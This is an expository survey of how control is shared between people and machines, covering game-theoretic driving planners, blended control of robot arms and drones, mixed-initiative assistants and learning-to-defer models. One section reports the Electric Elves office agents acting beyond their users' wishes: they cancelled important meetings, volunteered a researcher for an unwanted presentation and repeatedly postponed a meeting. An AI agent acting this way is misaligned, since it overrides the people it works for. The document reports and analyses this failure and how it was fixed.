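The automated car watches how other drivers move, estimates their social value orientation angles, and uses these to predict what they will do next. It calculates an equilibrium in which each driver's plan is the best response to the others'. *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles* reports that adding social value orientation reduced errors in predicting people's paths by 25% in tests on recorded highway traffic. This is useful for a planner that depends on anticipating other drivers' responses, though more accurate predictions don't guarantee better decisions. *Sharing is Caring*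 (Buckman, Pierson and colleagues, 2020) applies the idea to junctions, letting automated cars swap places in what would otherwise be a strict first-come, first-served queue.

An estimate of someone else's selfishness doesn't settle how considerate the car itself should be. In 2018 Sun and colleagues proposed adding courtesy to the car's costs. The courtesy term measures how much worse off the car's behaviour makes another driver, and a weight, *λ* (lambda), sets how much this matters:

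total cost = the car's own cost + *λ* × the extra cost to the other driver

Suppose merging now saves the car 3 seconds and delays the driver behind by 4. A car that weights the other driver's delay by *λ* = 0.5 merges, because the weighted total is −3 + 2 = −1. With *λ* = 1 the total is +1, and the car waits. The designer also has to choose a baseline for measuring the extra delay. The driver behind might lose 4 seconds compared with an empty road but only 1 compared with the car merging a little later.

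*A simulation study of cooperative and autonomous vehicles (CAV)* compares five courtesy strategies and finds that vehicles can benefit from their own courtesy, particularly in heavy traffic. At the same level of courtesy in moderate or heavy traffic, a strategy called egoism kept vehicles moving better than altruism did but was less safe.

### Priority for aggressive drivers

A different way to use drivers' attitudes is to let the most aggressive go first. In *GamePlan*, Chandra and Manocha (2021) propose this for roundabouts, merges and junctions without signals. Their system watches each vehicle for five seconds and scores its driver's aggressiveness from signs such as speeding, overtaking and zigzagging. It treats the scores as bids in an auction, and vehicles cross in order from the highest bid to the lowest. The reasoning is that impatient drivers are the most likely to go out of turn,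 so they will probably keep to an order that puts them first.

Chandra and Manocha simulated a four-way junction where each driver had a 50% chance of being aggressive. The collision rate was 0.79% when their planner set the order, 8.29% when an auction with money set it, and 15.87% when drivers went in order of arrival. They also staged two merges with real drivers. In one, the planner set the order and the more cautious driver gave way. In the other, a different pair drove without the planner, and both stopped for 8 seconds before one moved. Two merges are too few to show much, and the low collision rate in simulation depends on drivers knowing the order and following it.

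Chandra and Manocha answer the worry that this rewards bad driving with a proof that cautious drivers would lose by acting aggressively. Suppose the first car gets through in 2 seconds and the second in 4. The system counts the benefit of speed as one divided by the time taken, so moving from second place to first adds 1/2 − 1/4 = 0.25. The driver's gain is this figure multiplied by their true aggressiveness score, so a driver whose true score is 2 gains 0.5. But to take first place, this driver has to behave like someone with a score of 3, and the auction charges 3 × 0.25 = 0.75, which leaves the driver 0.25 worse off.

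The proof is correct for an auction that collects payment. No one collects payment on the road, and Chandra and Manocha instead treat the risk a driver takes by going earlier as the payment. But if the surrounding cars reliably let aggressive drivers through, that risk shrinks and deters aggression less. The proof also assumes that a driver's present style reflects that driver's true preference. Someone who learns over several months that pushing in works will get a higher score. The argument therefore doesn't show that giving aggressive drivers priority leaves aggression unrewarded once people get used to the arrangement.

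Safety is still a good reason to give way to a reckless driver in a single encounter. The planner in Chandra, Wang and colleagues (2022), *Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Driving among Risk-Aware Human Drivers*, recognises aggressive drivers, yields to them and keeps a greater distance. A car can do this without treating aggressive drivers as entitled to priority, much as Mobileye's rules require a car to brake for someone who ignores the car's right-of-way.

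### From fixed roles to several possible replies

Planners in the 2010s usually gave the car a fixed role. Zhang, Han and Grammatico (2023) observe in *Automated Lane Merging via Game Theory and Branch Model Predictive Control* that most leader-follower methods make the automated car the leader, often without a clear reason, and that it can be hard to tell who is leading on a real road. Their planner calculates several equilibria, including one in which the car leads and one in which it follows.

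It then draws up a plan shaped like a tree. Suppose a car needs to merge and can't tell whether the driver alongside will yield. The first part of the plan has to be safe in either case. The plan then splits into two branches. In one, the car merges ahead of the driver, and in the other, it slows down and merges behind. As the driver moves, the car updates its estimate of which branch it will need. This is less cautious than requiring the entire plan to be safe against every possible response, and less risky than assuming one response from the start. Zhang and colleagues tested the planner in simulations based on real traffic data.

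Planners have since become more varied. *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (Lin and Tian, 2025) surveys methods that combine game theory with machine learning and fit the game to the situation. At a merge, a planner may use a Bayesian game, in which each side is uncertain about the other's aims, and estimate from a driver's movements how willing that driver is to yield. In a roundabout, it has to revise its estimates as new vehicles enter. Some recent planners use mean-field games, which replace a large number of individual opponents with their average effect, so they are not limited to one human driver. Lin and Tian caution that these methods are still difficult to make both realistic and reliable across different conditions.

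Newer planners still use older ideas. *Drive with SVO (2026)*, for example, again bases a car's decisions on social value orientation, aiming to make the car interact as naturally as a human driver does. The biggest change since 2016 is that the car no longer has to assume that all drivers are of one kind or that it always leads.

### Are people rational enough for this?

All these methods need some model of how people choose, and critics doubt that drivers maximise a reward. Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2021) tested this in *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles*. They rebuilt the driver model from the 2016 planner and compared it with drone recordings of German motorway drivers who didn't know they were being filmed.

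Researchers took 5,581 cases in which a driver moved one lane to the left and tried to learn a separate set of reward weights from each. The procedure failed in 2,302 cases. For each of the remaining 3,279, they placed a simulated driver with the learned weights in the same situation in which the human had changed lanes, and gave it perfect knowledge of where the surrounding vehicles would go.

| What the simulated driver did | Share of cases |
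|---|---|
| Changed lanes, as the human had | 40.2% |
| Collided with another vehicle | 26.7% |
| Stayed behind the vehicle ahead | 18.1% |
| Left the road | 15.0% |

Even the simulated drivers that did change lanes were closer in time to hitting the vehicle ahead when they moved over than the humans had been. These are poor results for a test that favoured the model. They don't show how often a car using the model would crash, because Siebinga and colleagues tested only the predictions, and a car that constantly replans can correct some errors. The simulated drivers also planned only a fifth of a second ahead, which may explain some of the collisions. Still, thousands of real lane changes are stronger evidence of how accurately the model describes drivers than ten volunteers in Sadigh's simulator.

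Defenders of negotiation can reply that the noisily rational model already allows for mistakes, and that social value orientation allows for people who aren't purely selfish. Level-*k* reasoning assumes that drivers think only a limited number of steps ahead about what others will do. Sadigh's volunteers didn't behave exactly as the model predicted, but they moved in the direction the planner intended. These replies are reasonable, and they support a modest case for negotiation. The dining-hall robot needed people to make a little room, and they did so without solving a game.

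How accurately a car must predict other drivers depends on the maneuver. If it backs up at a junction to let another driver go first and that driver doesn't go, they both lose a few seconds. If it pulls in front of someone and relies on that person to brake, a wrong prediction can cause a crash. A car could safely use an imperfect model to decide when to invite, edge forward or wait, as long as a separate rule, such as Mobileye's minimum gap, stops it from completing a merge that only works if the other driver cooperates.

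## The case for sharing control by degrees

In shared autonomy, a person and a machine jointly steer a robot arm, wheelchair or remote manipulator. The machine can yield partly to the person, by an amount that varies from moment to moment, rather than either obeying completely or taking over.

Sharing control by degrees is most appealing when a device is hard to steer by hand. For example, a robot gripper moves and turns in three dimensions, but a joystick used to steer it tilts in only two. As early as 1963, the engineer Ray Goertz proposed radioactive-material manipulators that could turn a crank properly even when the operator moved imprecisely.

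### Inferring the goal and mixing the commands

The standard method is policy blending, which Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, developed from their earlier conference paper, *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation* (2012). The robot estimates what the person is trying to do, works out how it would do that itself, and mixes the two commands:

executed command = (1 − *α*) × person's command + *α* × robot's command

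The robot's weight, *α* (alpha), runs from 0, where the person has full control, to 1, where the robot does. Many older aids fit this formula. A force field that nudges a robot away from obstacles is a blend with a constant weight, and an arm that takes over for the last part of a grasp is a blend whose weight jumps from 0 to 1. *Blending Primitive Policies in Shared Control for Assisted Teleoperation* (2022) calls the formula deceptively simple because the right weight depends on the task, the robot's uncertainty, and the user's skill, intention and preferences.

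The robot could estimate the goal by assuming that the person wants whichever object is nearest to the gripper, but this ignores where the gripper came from. Dragan and Srinivasa also tried a method that compares detours. For each object, it adds the length of the path so far to the length of the shortest remaining route, then subtracts the length of the shortest route from the starting point to the object. The larger this detour, the less likely the person is to want that object.

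Suppose the gripper has travelled 20 cm. A cup was 30 cm away at the start and is 20 cm away now, so going to it would make the whole path 10 cm longer than the direct route. A bottle was 50 cm away and is now 31 cm away, so its detour is only 1 cm. If both objects were equally likely targets at first, and every 5 cm of detour divides an object's likelihood by *e* (about 2.7), the bottle is now the target with a probability of 86%, even though the cup is nearer. On recorded movements towards the farther of two objects, the detour method identified the right object for significantly more of the journey than the nearest-object method did. It can fail when one object is directly behind another, because a small wobble on the way to the near one makes the far one look more likely.

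The robot's share of control rises with its confidence. One simple measure of confidence is 1 − *d*/*D*, where *d* is the gripper's distance from the predicted object and *D* is the distance beyond which confidence is zero. If *D* is 40 cm, confidence reaches 0.75 when the gripper is 10 cm away. The designer must also decide how much control the robot gets at each level of confidence.

Dragan and Srinivasa tested two ways of sharing control with eight students, who steered a robot arm by moving their own arms in front of a body-tracking sensor. In a "timid" mode, the robot's share of control rose with its confidence but never reached full control. In an "aggressive" mode, the robot took over as soon as its confidence passed a threshold. They varied whether the robot's guess was right and whether the object was easy to reach.

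Tasks took about 28 seconds on average, and 30 seconds longer when the robot guessed wrong than when it guessed right. The aggressive mode was 19 seconds slower overall, but only because the experimenters made the robot guess wrong half the time. When the robot guessed right on hard tasks, the aggressive mode was faster for every student. Dragan and Srinivasa estimate that aggressive help saves time if the robot is wrong in fewer than 16% of cases, though a sample of eight students is too small to make that figure precise.

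The students mostly preferred whichever mode was faster. But when the task was easy and the guess was correct, some chose the timid mode even though it was slightly slower, because they felt more in control. This may explain why earlier studies disagreed. Users in one preferred full automation for a complicated planning problem, while users in another preferred manual control for grasping objects.

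### When the average serves neither party

Blending works badly when the robot has the wrong goal. Suppose the person wants a cup on the right and commands the gripper to move at +4 cm/s, while the robot has settled on a cup to the left and commands −2 cm/s. With a robot weight of 0.6, the gripper moves at

0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × (−2) = 0.4 cm/s

If the right-hand cup is 12 cm away, the gripper takes 30 seconds to reach it instead of 3. The robot doesn't reach its own cup either. At a weight of two-thirds, the gripper would stop.

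Dragan and Srinivasa prove that the person can always escape such a standstill, except in contrived cases such as a robot that always opposes the person with exactly the weight needed to cancel the command. The person can push in another direction or push harder. If the robot's weight stays at two-thirds, for example, doubling the command to 8 cm/s would move the gripper right at about 1.3 cm/s. Moving against the robot also lowers its confidence, which returns control to the person. The drawback is that the person has to work hardest when the robot's help is least useful.

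*Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (2025) caps the robot's weight at 0.8 to limit the damage, so that the person always keeps some control. But the robot can still override the person's choice of direction. In the example above, a weight of 0.8 would move the gripper left at 0.8 cm/s, away from the cup the person wants.

*Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (2021) addresses wrong guesses that arise when the person's goal isn't one the robot knows. If a robot knows about only two cups and the person wants to wipe the table, one cup may still look much more likely to be the goal than the other, although neither explains the person's movements. The method therefore checks how well the most likely goal explains those movements, and the robot hands back control if it explains them poorly.

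Even with better goal inference, averaging the user's command with the software's can give bad results. If a wheelchair user steers left around a pillar and the software steers right, an equal mix can drive the chair into the pillar. In *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*, Trautman (2015) proves that blending one preferred path from each party is generally suboptimal for safety, efficiency and agreement with the user when either party has more than one reasonable path. Trautman also argues that many systems count the user's input twice, once to infer a goal for the robot's plan and again when they mix in the user's command.

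### Alternatives to averaging

Trautman would have the software compare all the safe paths and choose the one that best combines safety, efficiency and fit with the user's input. At the pillar, the software may rate the route on the right slightly higher, but if the user steers left and there is a safe route on that side, the robot takes it. This avoids choosing a weight by rule of thumb. The argument is mathematical and includes no experiments, so it doesn't show how the method would work with real users.

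*Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) summarises a 2015 method by Javdani and colleagues for helping a person when the robot is unsure of their goal. The method treats assistance as a planning problem in which the robot can observe everything except the goal. It scores each possible move against every goal, then averages the scores according to how likely the goals are, rather than committing to the most likely one. To keep the calculation manageable, it assumes that the goal will become clear after the next move.

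For example, suppose two cups are 30 cm ahead of a gripper, one 10 cm to the left and one 10 cm to the right. The gripper's next move is 10 cm long. Moving straight ahead leaves it 22.4 cm from either cup. Heading for the left cup leaves it 21.6 cm from the target if the person wants that cup, and 24.4 cm if they want the other. If the cups are equally likely, heading left leaves an average of 23.0 cm, so moving straight ahead is better. Heading left becomes the better of the two moves once the left cup's probability passes about 73%. The robot can therefore help from the start by moving closer to both cups.

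This method needs a list of possible goals, a model of how the device moves and a model of how people steer. Reddy and colleagues wanted to do without all three. Their software learns by trial and error to estimate the future reward of each action, and treats the person's command as information about the situation. It then rejects actions that score too far below the best one and carries out whichever remaining action is closest to the person's command.

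They tested it on Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing site. Suppose the software gives the six possible actions these scores, measured from the worst action:

| | Main engine on | Main engine off |
|---|---|---|
| Steer left | 7 | 3 |
| Don't steer | 10 | 0 |
| Steer right | 5 | 2 |

A setting called tolerance determines how far below the best score an action may fall. If the best action scores 10, a tolerance of 0.6 means that an action must score at least 4. Steering left with the engine off scores only 3, so if the player tries it, the software instead steers left with the engine on, which is the closest acceptable action. The craft still goes where the player steers, but the engine slows its fall. With a tolerance of 0.8, the software would carry out the player's command unchanged.

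Twelve people each played 30 games alone and 30 with this help. All of them landed successfully more often and crashed less often with help. The software had no data on where the landing site was, so it needed the player's commands to find it. On its own, it crashed less often than the assisted players but succeeded less often. Players said the help was good at preventing crashes but somewhat inconsistent, and that it slowed the descent by steadying the craft too aggressively.

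In a second test, four people flew a real drone to a landing pad while pointing its camera at a chosen object. They rarely reached the pad alone but consistently did so with the software's help. Reddy and colleagues set the tolerance to 1 whenever the person pressed a key and to 0 otherwise, so the person and the software took turns. Typically, people first turned the camera towards the object and then let the software fly. The test therefore provides little evidence about choosing the nearest acceptable action.

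In a larger study of drone landings, *Reinforcement Learning for Shared Autonomy Drone Landings* (2022), 28 people tried to land on one of nine platforms in conditions where depth was hard to judge. The software wasn't told which platform they wanted. Its help raised their success rate from 51.4% to 98.2%, and they found assisted flying less demanding. In this study, people preferred the method that worked better, perhaps because the task was so hard without help.

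### Leading and following by force

When a person and a robot carry a table together, each can feel the other push and pull. Many carrying robots always follow, estimating where the person wants to go. *Implicit Communication in Human-Robot Collaborative Transport* (2025) points out that this can be too restrictive when the robot could contribute more. Mörtl and colleagues (2012) instead designed a way for the partners to negotiate the lead through their actions on the object.

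*Robots Taking Initiative in Collaborative Object Manipulation* (2023) studied how people do this by having pairs carry a tray to one of three places about 2.4 metres away. The researchers privately gave each carrier a destination or none, and forbade talking, gestures and eye contact, so the pairs had to settle the direction by touch. The researchers measured how hard each person pushed towards each destination.

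A robot's controller needs different aims for leading and following. In *A Sensorimotor Reinforcement Learning Framework for Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2016), a leading robot corrects the object's position, while a following robot reduces the force at its grip. If the person pulls right, the follower moves right until the pull fades, but a leader keeps moving the object towards its target.

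The robot can use the same force to decide whether to lead or follow. *DTRT* (2025) describes a robot that can't avoid every obstacle by itself. The robot leads while the person applies almost no force. When the person pushes to steer around an obstacle, the system gives more weight to the path it predicts the person wants. Yanan Li and colleagues (2015) adjusted the roles continuously. According to Farhadi and colleagues, Li's method treats the two carriers as players in a game and uses the game's equilibrium to set how firmly the robot resists being pushed.

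A person can take the lead by applying force, without pressing a button or explaining why. But a lack of force is hard to interpret, because the person may be happy with the robot's route or may not have noticed the obstacle ahead. *DTRT*'s rule has the robot lead in both cases, so it relies on the person to watch for hazards the robot can't avoid.

### Learning where the person should steer

Software can also learn how to divide control. *Learning to Arbitrate Human and Robot Control using Disagreement between Sub-Policies* (Oh, Toussaint and Mainprice, 2021) starts from the observation that a robot most needs guidance at decision points, where it has several sensible options, such as passing an obstacle on either side or reaching for one of two objects.

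The software works out which direction the robot would take for each possible goal. It represents each direction as a bell-shaped curve around a circle, then adds the curves together. If the total has one peak, either the directions agree or one goal dominates, and the robot should have more control. If it has several peaks, the directions conflict, and the person should have more control.

The software was trained to do this by reinforcement learning. It gained reward for reaching the object and lost reward for collisions. It also lost reward for departing from the person's command at decision points and, elsewhere, for departing from the best command for the goal the person turned out to want. After training, the software mostly followed the person on the approach to an obstacle, then took more control to steer around it. It gave the person more control again for choosing an object, then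 helped with the grasp. This division keeps the software from averaging a left command and a right command at a pillar.

Oh and colleagues tested the method on simulated users, with 15 runs for each kind of user. For users who headed straight for the object regardless of obstacles, it reduced runs with collisions from 7 to 2 and raised successes from 11 to 13. For users who misjudged where the object was, successes rose from 3 to 8. Users who moved erratically succeeded in 14 runs both with and without help. Real people may respond differently, because they adapt to assistance. In Dragan and Srinivasa's study, the students moved less precisely when the robot helped aggressively, which made their goals harder to predict.

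### Combining a person with a pretrained robot model

Newer robots can run on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. These models can perform many tasks but often fail when someone moves the objects or changes the task. *SAPS* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lets a person correct one such model, π0.5, with a game controller and no further training. The model has full control while the person does nothing. When the person gives a command, one of three rules applies.

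Under the takeover rule, the person gets full control. The equal-blend rule gives each party a weight of 0.5. The agreement-based rule sets the model's weight from the angle *θ* (theta) between the two commands:

*α* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−6 cos *θ*))

The model's weight is more than 0.99 if the commands point the same way, 0.5 if they are at right angles, and about 0.002 if they are opposite. In the earlier disagreement between +4 and −2 cm/s, the gripper would move at almost 4 cm/s. The rule is less responsive to small corrections. When the person steers 60 degrees away from the model's direction, the model still has 95% of the control.

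Zhou and colleagues don't blend the person's gripper commands with the model's, presumably because a partial command to open could drop the object. If the person opens or closes the gripper on the real robot, the model can't reverse that for five seconds.

Fourteen people without disabilities used the system in simulation, and 13 of them also used a real robot arm. The simulated tasks were putting cups on plates and objects in drawers, and the real ones were stacking cups and taking a pen out of a cup. Participants didn't know which rule was active.

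| Who controlled the arm | Success in simulation | Success with the real arm |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| Person alone | 44.0% | 34.5% |
| Both, with takeover | 65.5% | 77.4% |
| Both, with equal blend | 44.0% | 64.3% |
| Both, with agreement-based blend | 75.0% | 67.2% |

On the real arm, all three rules did significantly better than the person alone, and people had to steer less than half the time. In simulation, the equal blend did not improve success, and people found it slightly more work than steering alone. Zhou and colleagues suggest this was because one task required the person to keep moving in the opposite direction to the model, so the two commands worked against each other.

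The results are strong evidence for combining a person with a model that often fails, but weaker evidence for averaging their commands. Takeover, which never mixes their commands, did best on the real arm. It also received 6 of the 13 first-place votes there, against 4 for the equal blend, 3 for the agreement-based rule and none for steering alone. Zhou and colleagues tested each rule's success only against manual control, so the order among the three rules is uncertain.

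The agreement-based rule also helped when the model was already good. In CALVIN, a simulated test of kitchen tasks, the model alone completed 91.3% of the steps it attempted. When a practised user corrected it, the rate rose to 94.9%, and the user had to steer only 13.7% of the time.

A 40-year-old man with quadriplegia, who was very experienced with robot arms, used a real arm in his home. He succeeded just as often with shared control as when steering alone, and finished 15.5% faster, but he ranked steering alone first and found it the least work. He is a single case and had no training with the shared system. However, Zhou and colleagues note that in an earlier study with 17 participants, four of them with spinal cord injuries, some people also cared more about keeping control than about performing better.

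*SAPS* relies on the direction of the person's command and does not measure the model's uncertainty. *BlenDAgger* (2026) does measure it, and gives the person more control when their command diverges from the robot's, when the robot's situation is unlike its training data, or when the person makes a large movement.

### Commands from brain signals

Shared control could matter most to people who can't use a joystick. Zhou and colleagues note that it has already let people operate complex robot arms through electrodes implanted in the brain. Farhadi and colleagues describe an exoskeleton for stroke rehabilitation in which signals from the scalp trigger a movement. The system then blends speed commands from the wearer's arm muscles with the robot's assistance.

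Brain signals are noisy and carry little information, which makes help more valuable but also makes it harder to tell what help the person wants. Suppose a decoder must distinguish "left" from "right" and each reading is correct 60% of the time. If both are equally likely at first and errors are independent, one "left" reading gives 60% confidence, three in a row give 77%, and five give 88%. A joystick that is right 95% of the time would give 95% confidence from a single reading. A robot that waits for several brain readings is slow to help, while one that acts on the first will often go the wrong way, and the person can correct it only through the same weak signal. Farhadi and colleagues recommend combining several kinds of signal and adapting the decoder to each user.

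### Who is responsible for a blended movement?

Suppose a robot arm knocks over a glass while the software has a weight of 0.6 in controlling the arm. The movement blended the person's command with the software's plan and matched neither, so it may seem that nobody is responsible for it.

Investigators can work out who contributed what to a blended command if the system records both commands and the blending weight at every step. They can then calculate what each command would have done alone. If only the person's command would have hit the glass, the question is whether the software should have prevented it. If only the robot's would have, the fault lies in its goal inference or its plan. At the pillar, neither command alone would have caused a collision, so the fault lies in the mixing rule, and whoever chose that rule is responsible.

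A record helps after an accident, but it doesn't show that the person could have prevented it. Some of Dragan and Srinivasa's students followed the aggressive robot's movements without realising they were no longer in control. It would be unfair to hold them responsible for what the arm did next. Farhadi and colleagues argue that keeping the human as leader preserves accountability, but add that the user must understand what the system is doing and is likely to do next.

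*What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026) examines ways to show users, during blended control, which object the robot predicts they want. One display draws a box around the predicted object. Another shows every candidate with a confidence score, coloured from red for low to green for high. Either could let a user see that the robot has chosen the wrong object before the arm moves far.

Takeover makes responsibility easier to assign because only one party has control at any moment. It also had the highest success rate on the real arm in *SAPS*, so designers may often be able to avoid blending. Takeover is less suitable for someone using a brain interface, who may be able to indicate a direction but not steer the whole movement. If that person took full control, they could lose the help that makes the arm usable.

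## The case for letting the better-placed party decide

A designer who chooses takeover instead of blending has to decide when control should switch between the person and the machine. One principle is to give each decision to whichever party will make it better, after allowing for the drawbacks of asking and of waiting for a reply. A machine that follows this principle passes a decision to a person who knows more and keeps it if the person knows less or can't answer in time, so it has no general duty to yield.

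### When to act without asking

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Horvitz (1999) worked out how confident a program should be before it acts unasked. Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher, was developing LookOut, an assistant for the email and calendar program Outlook. When the user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. If the probability was high enough, it opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for the user to check.

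The calculation needs four utilities, which are numbers for how good each outcome is for the user. The ones below are invented.

| | User wants the action | User doesn't want it |
|---|---|---|
| Program acts | 10 | −8 |
| Program does nothing | 4 | 10 |

If the user wants the action with probability *p*, acting is worth 10*p* − 8(1 − *p*) on average, or 18*p* − 8. Doing nothing is worth 4*p* + 10(1 − *p*), or 10 − 6*p*. The two are equal when 24*p* = 18, so the program should act if it is more than 75% confident.

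This threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Acting when the user doesn't want it loses 18 points compared with doing nothing, while doing nothing when the user wants help loses 6 compared with acting. The threshold is therefore 18/(18 + 6), or 75%. Horvitz expected the utilities to change with the situation. If the user is concentrating on other work, an unwanted action might be worth −20 instead of −8, which would raise the threshold to 83%. If the user is in a hurry, missed help might be worth −8 instead of 4, which would lower the threshold to 50%.

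The program can also ask. Asking usually does less harm than an unwanted action, but it is less useful than doing what the user wanted. Suppose asking is worth 8 points if the user wants the action and 6 if not, for an average of 6 + 2*p*. The program should then do nothing below 50% confidence, ask between 50% and 87.5%, and act above that. At 75%, asking is worth 7.5 points and the other two options are worth 5.5 each. But if the question interrupts something important and is therefore worth 3 points less, asking is never the best option, and the program should again act above 75% confidence and do nothing below it.

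LookOut used two thresholds of this kind. If it asked and got no answer, it waited for a time that depended on how likely the user was to want help, then made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. It could also do less when it was unsure. If it couldn't work out the day of a meeting, it showed the relevant week instead of guessing. Users could change the utilities or set the thresholds directly, which matters because the formula can't determine how annoying an interruption is. Horvitz reports data on when several users were ready for help, but no trial of whether the thresholds left users better off.

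Later systems use simpler versions of the same calculation. The household robot in *PACT* (2026) asks when its estimated probability of needing to ask is greater than the penalty for asking divided by the penalty for an error. If the penalty for an error is five times the penalty for asking, the robot asks when that probability is above 20%.

### The office agents that cancelled the wrong meetings

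An agent that asks a person a question may not get an answer. Researchers at the University of Southern California had this problem with Electric Elves, a team of software agents that helped a research group with its daily routine. Each member had an agent called Friday, which could postpone meetings, volunteer its user for a presentation and order lunch. Friday's hardest job was to judge whether its user would reach a meeting on time. The user generally knew better than Friday but might not reply, and the other people at the meeting needed an answer.

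*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes how the first version of Friday failed. For each training example, Friday recorded about a dozen facts about the situation, then asked the user what to do and whether it should make such decisions itself in future. From these examples it built two decision trees, which are sets of branching questions, one to choose an action and the other to choose whether to hand the decision to the user. After handing over a decision, Friday waited indefinitely for the user's answer while the other people sat in the meeting room.

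The researchers added a time limit, so that Friday acted on its own if the user didn't answer within five minutes. This helped, but when the agents began running around the clock, they made some serious mistakes. Tambe's agent cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had generalised too far from its examples, and it also volunteered Tambe for a presentation he didn't want to give. Pynadath's agent cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out. Another agent postponed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

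A fixed time limit treats all decisions alike. It works when the agent's decision will be nearly as good as the user's, but is dangerous when a wrong guess could cancel an important meeting. Scerri and colleagues replaced it with planned sequences of transfers of control. In the plan they write as H(5)A, the human has five minutes to decide before control passes to the agent. A plan can also include steps that allow more time, such as postponing the meeting once.

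To compare plans, the agent needs to know how good each party's decision is likely to be, how soon each is likely to respond, how much the delay harms the group, and how much harm a postponement does. In an invented example, the user's decision is worth 10 points and that of the agent, Friday, is worth 6. The user has an 80% chance of replying in the next five minutes, and Friday will decide if no reply comes. Waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 6 = 9.2 points, minus the points lost to the delay.

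Well before the meeting, a five-minute delay might subtract 1 point, so Friday should wait, because waiting scores 8.2 and deciding scores 6. Once everyone has gathered, the same delay might subtract 8 points, and Friday does better by deciding at once. It does better still by postponing the meeting, if that subtracts 1 point and reduces the penalty for waiting to 1 again, for a total of 7.2. If people are so tired of postponements that another would subtract 4 points, the total drops to 4.2, and Friday should decide.

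By the same comparison, the agent should take a decision back when the expected harm from further waiting is greater than the advantage of having the user decide. If the harm grows at a steady rate and the user is equally likely to reply at any moment, that point never comes, and an agent that was right to ask should keep waiting. In the meetings, however, the harm grew faster the longer people sat in the room.

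Scerri and colleagues calculated the best plans with a Markov decision process, which finds the best action for every situation the agent might reach, given what is likely to happen next. Each meeting had 2,800 possible situations. The plan could change as the user moved around, because people took an average of five minutes to answer at their desks but an hour on a handheld device. For a small meeting with the user in the office, leaving the decision with the user indefinitely had a value of −277 in the model. Having the agent decide alone was worth 14.8, and asking the user first was worth 41.9 if the agent could take the decision back. The penalties the researchers chose also ruled out more than three postponements. Users could add their own limits, and some forbade their agents to move meetings to lunchtime.

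Ten people used Electric Elves heavily between June and December 2000, and the agents monitored nearly 700 meetings. None of the serious mistakes recurred under the new plans. The remaining mistakes were usually minor, such as handing a decision to the user a few minutes too early. The evidence comes from the researchers' own group, and they didn't run the old and new versions side by side, but months of daily use are a more demanding test than a short experiment. The agents also made some users prefer to arrive a minute or two early, in case their agent decided they were late and postponed the meeting.

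### Learning which decisions to pass on

Friday's designers estimated by hand how good the user's decisions would be. Learning to defer gets this information from data, by training a model to choose whether to make each decision itself or pass it to a person.

*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) developed learning to defer from an older method called rejection learning, in which a model hands over cases when its confidence is too low. Rejection learning applies the same penalty to every case handed over, as if the recipient were equally good at all of them. Learning to defer instead bases the penalty on the errors the person actually makes.

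Madras and colleagues give the example of software that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, but is unreliable on the kind without pigment. Suppose the software gets about 70% of these cases right and the doctor about 60%. If the software deferred whenever it was less than 80% confident, it would send these cases to the doctor, who would make more mistakes. It should decide them itself despite its low confidence. If the software is 85% accurate on another disease and the doctor is 95% accurate, it should defer even though it is fairly confident. Likewise, if the doctor's decisions are unfair to one group of patients and the software's are less so, the software should defer less often on that group.

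Mozannar and Sontag (2020) prove in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* that the most accurate rule is to defer whenever the expert is at least as likely as the model to be right. A designer can add a penalty for using the expert's time. If that penalty is 5% of the penalty for an error, a model that is 85% likely to be right should defer only to an expert at least 90% likely to be right.

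Their training method treats "defer" as one more possible answer. For each past case, the training data contain the correct answer and the expert's answer. Training raises the model's score for the correct answer and, if the expert was right, also raises its score for deferring. The model can therefore learn where the expert is strong, even if the data don't show what information the expert uses. On a new case, it gives the highest-scoring response.

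Mozannar and Sontag train the model's answers and its deferral rule together, because a model that will hand some cases to a human expert doesn't need to be good at those cases. Suppose 60 of every 100 cases are type A and 40 are type B, and the expert is right on 95% of type A but only 60% of type B. A model with limited capacity could reach 70% on both types, or 90% on type B and only 50% on type A. The first option is more accurate when the model works alone, at 70% overall against 66%, but if the expert takes every type A case, the second raises combined accuracy to 93%, against 85% for the first.

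| | Model alone | Expert takes type A, model takes type B |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained for both types | 70 right | 85 right |
| Model trained mainly for type B | 66 right | 93 right |

The specialist model is less accurate on its own but works better with a human. A designer who picked the most accurate model first and then added a rule for deferring to the human would miss the best combination.

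In *Classification Under Human Assistance* (2020), De, Okati and colleagues trained classifiers to leave a limited number of cases to people. On medical data, the combination outperformed both full automation and people working alone. They also proved that finding the best division of cases is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves it efficiently in general, so they used an approximation.

These methods depend on past records of a person's decisions, which may not show how the person will perform once a machine starts handing over work. *Reinforcement Learning Under Algorithmic Triage* (2021) warns that switching control back and forth adds to the person's mental load and may make their decisions unpredictably worse. Madras and colleagues tested their system with simulated decision makers, which don't get tired or lose track. A designer can also have the person and the AI share the decision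 at each step. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025), an AI narrowed the options in a wildfire game and people chose among them, which produced better results than either achieved alone.

### Decisions that depend on earlier ones

A diagnosis is often a single decision, but a robot or software agent makes many in a row. If an agent has an independent 95% chance of getting each step right, it completes 20 steps without a mistake only about 36% of the time. So it may seem confident enough to act alone at each step and still need help with the task as a whole.

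In Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez's *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty* (2021), the system compares deferring now with deferring at the next step, accounting for the long-term effects of what it does in between. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes this as an optimal-stopping problem, a choice of when best to stop waiting. While it waits, the agent may learn that it doesn't need help, but it may also do something irreversible.

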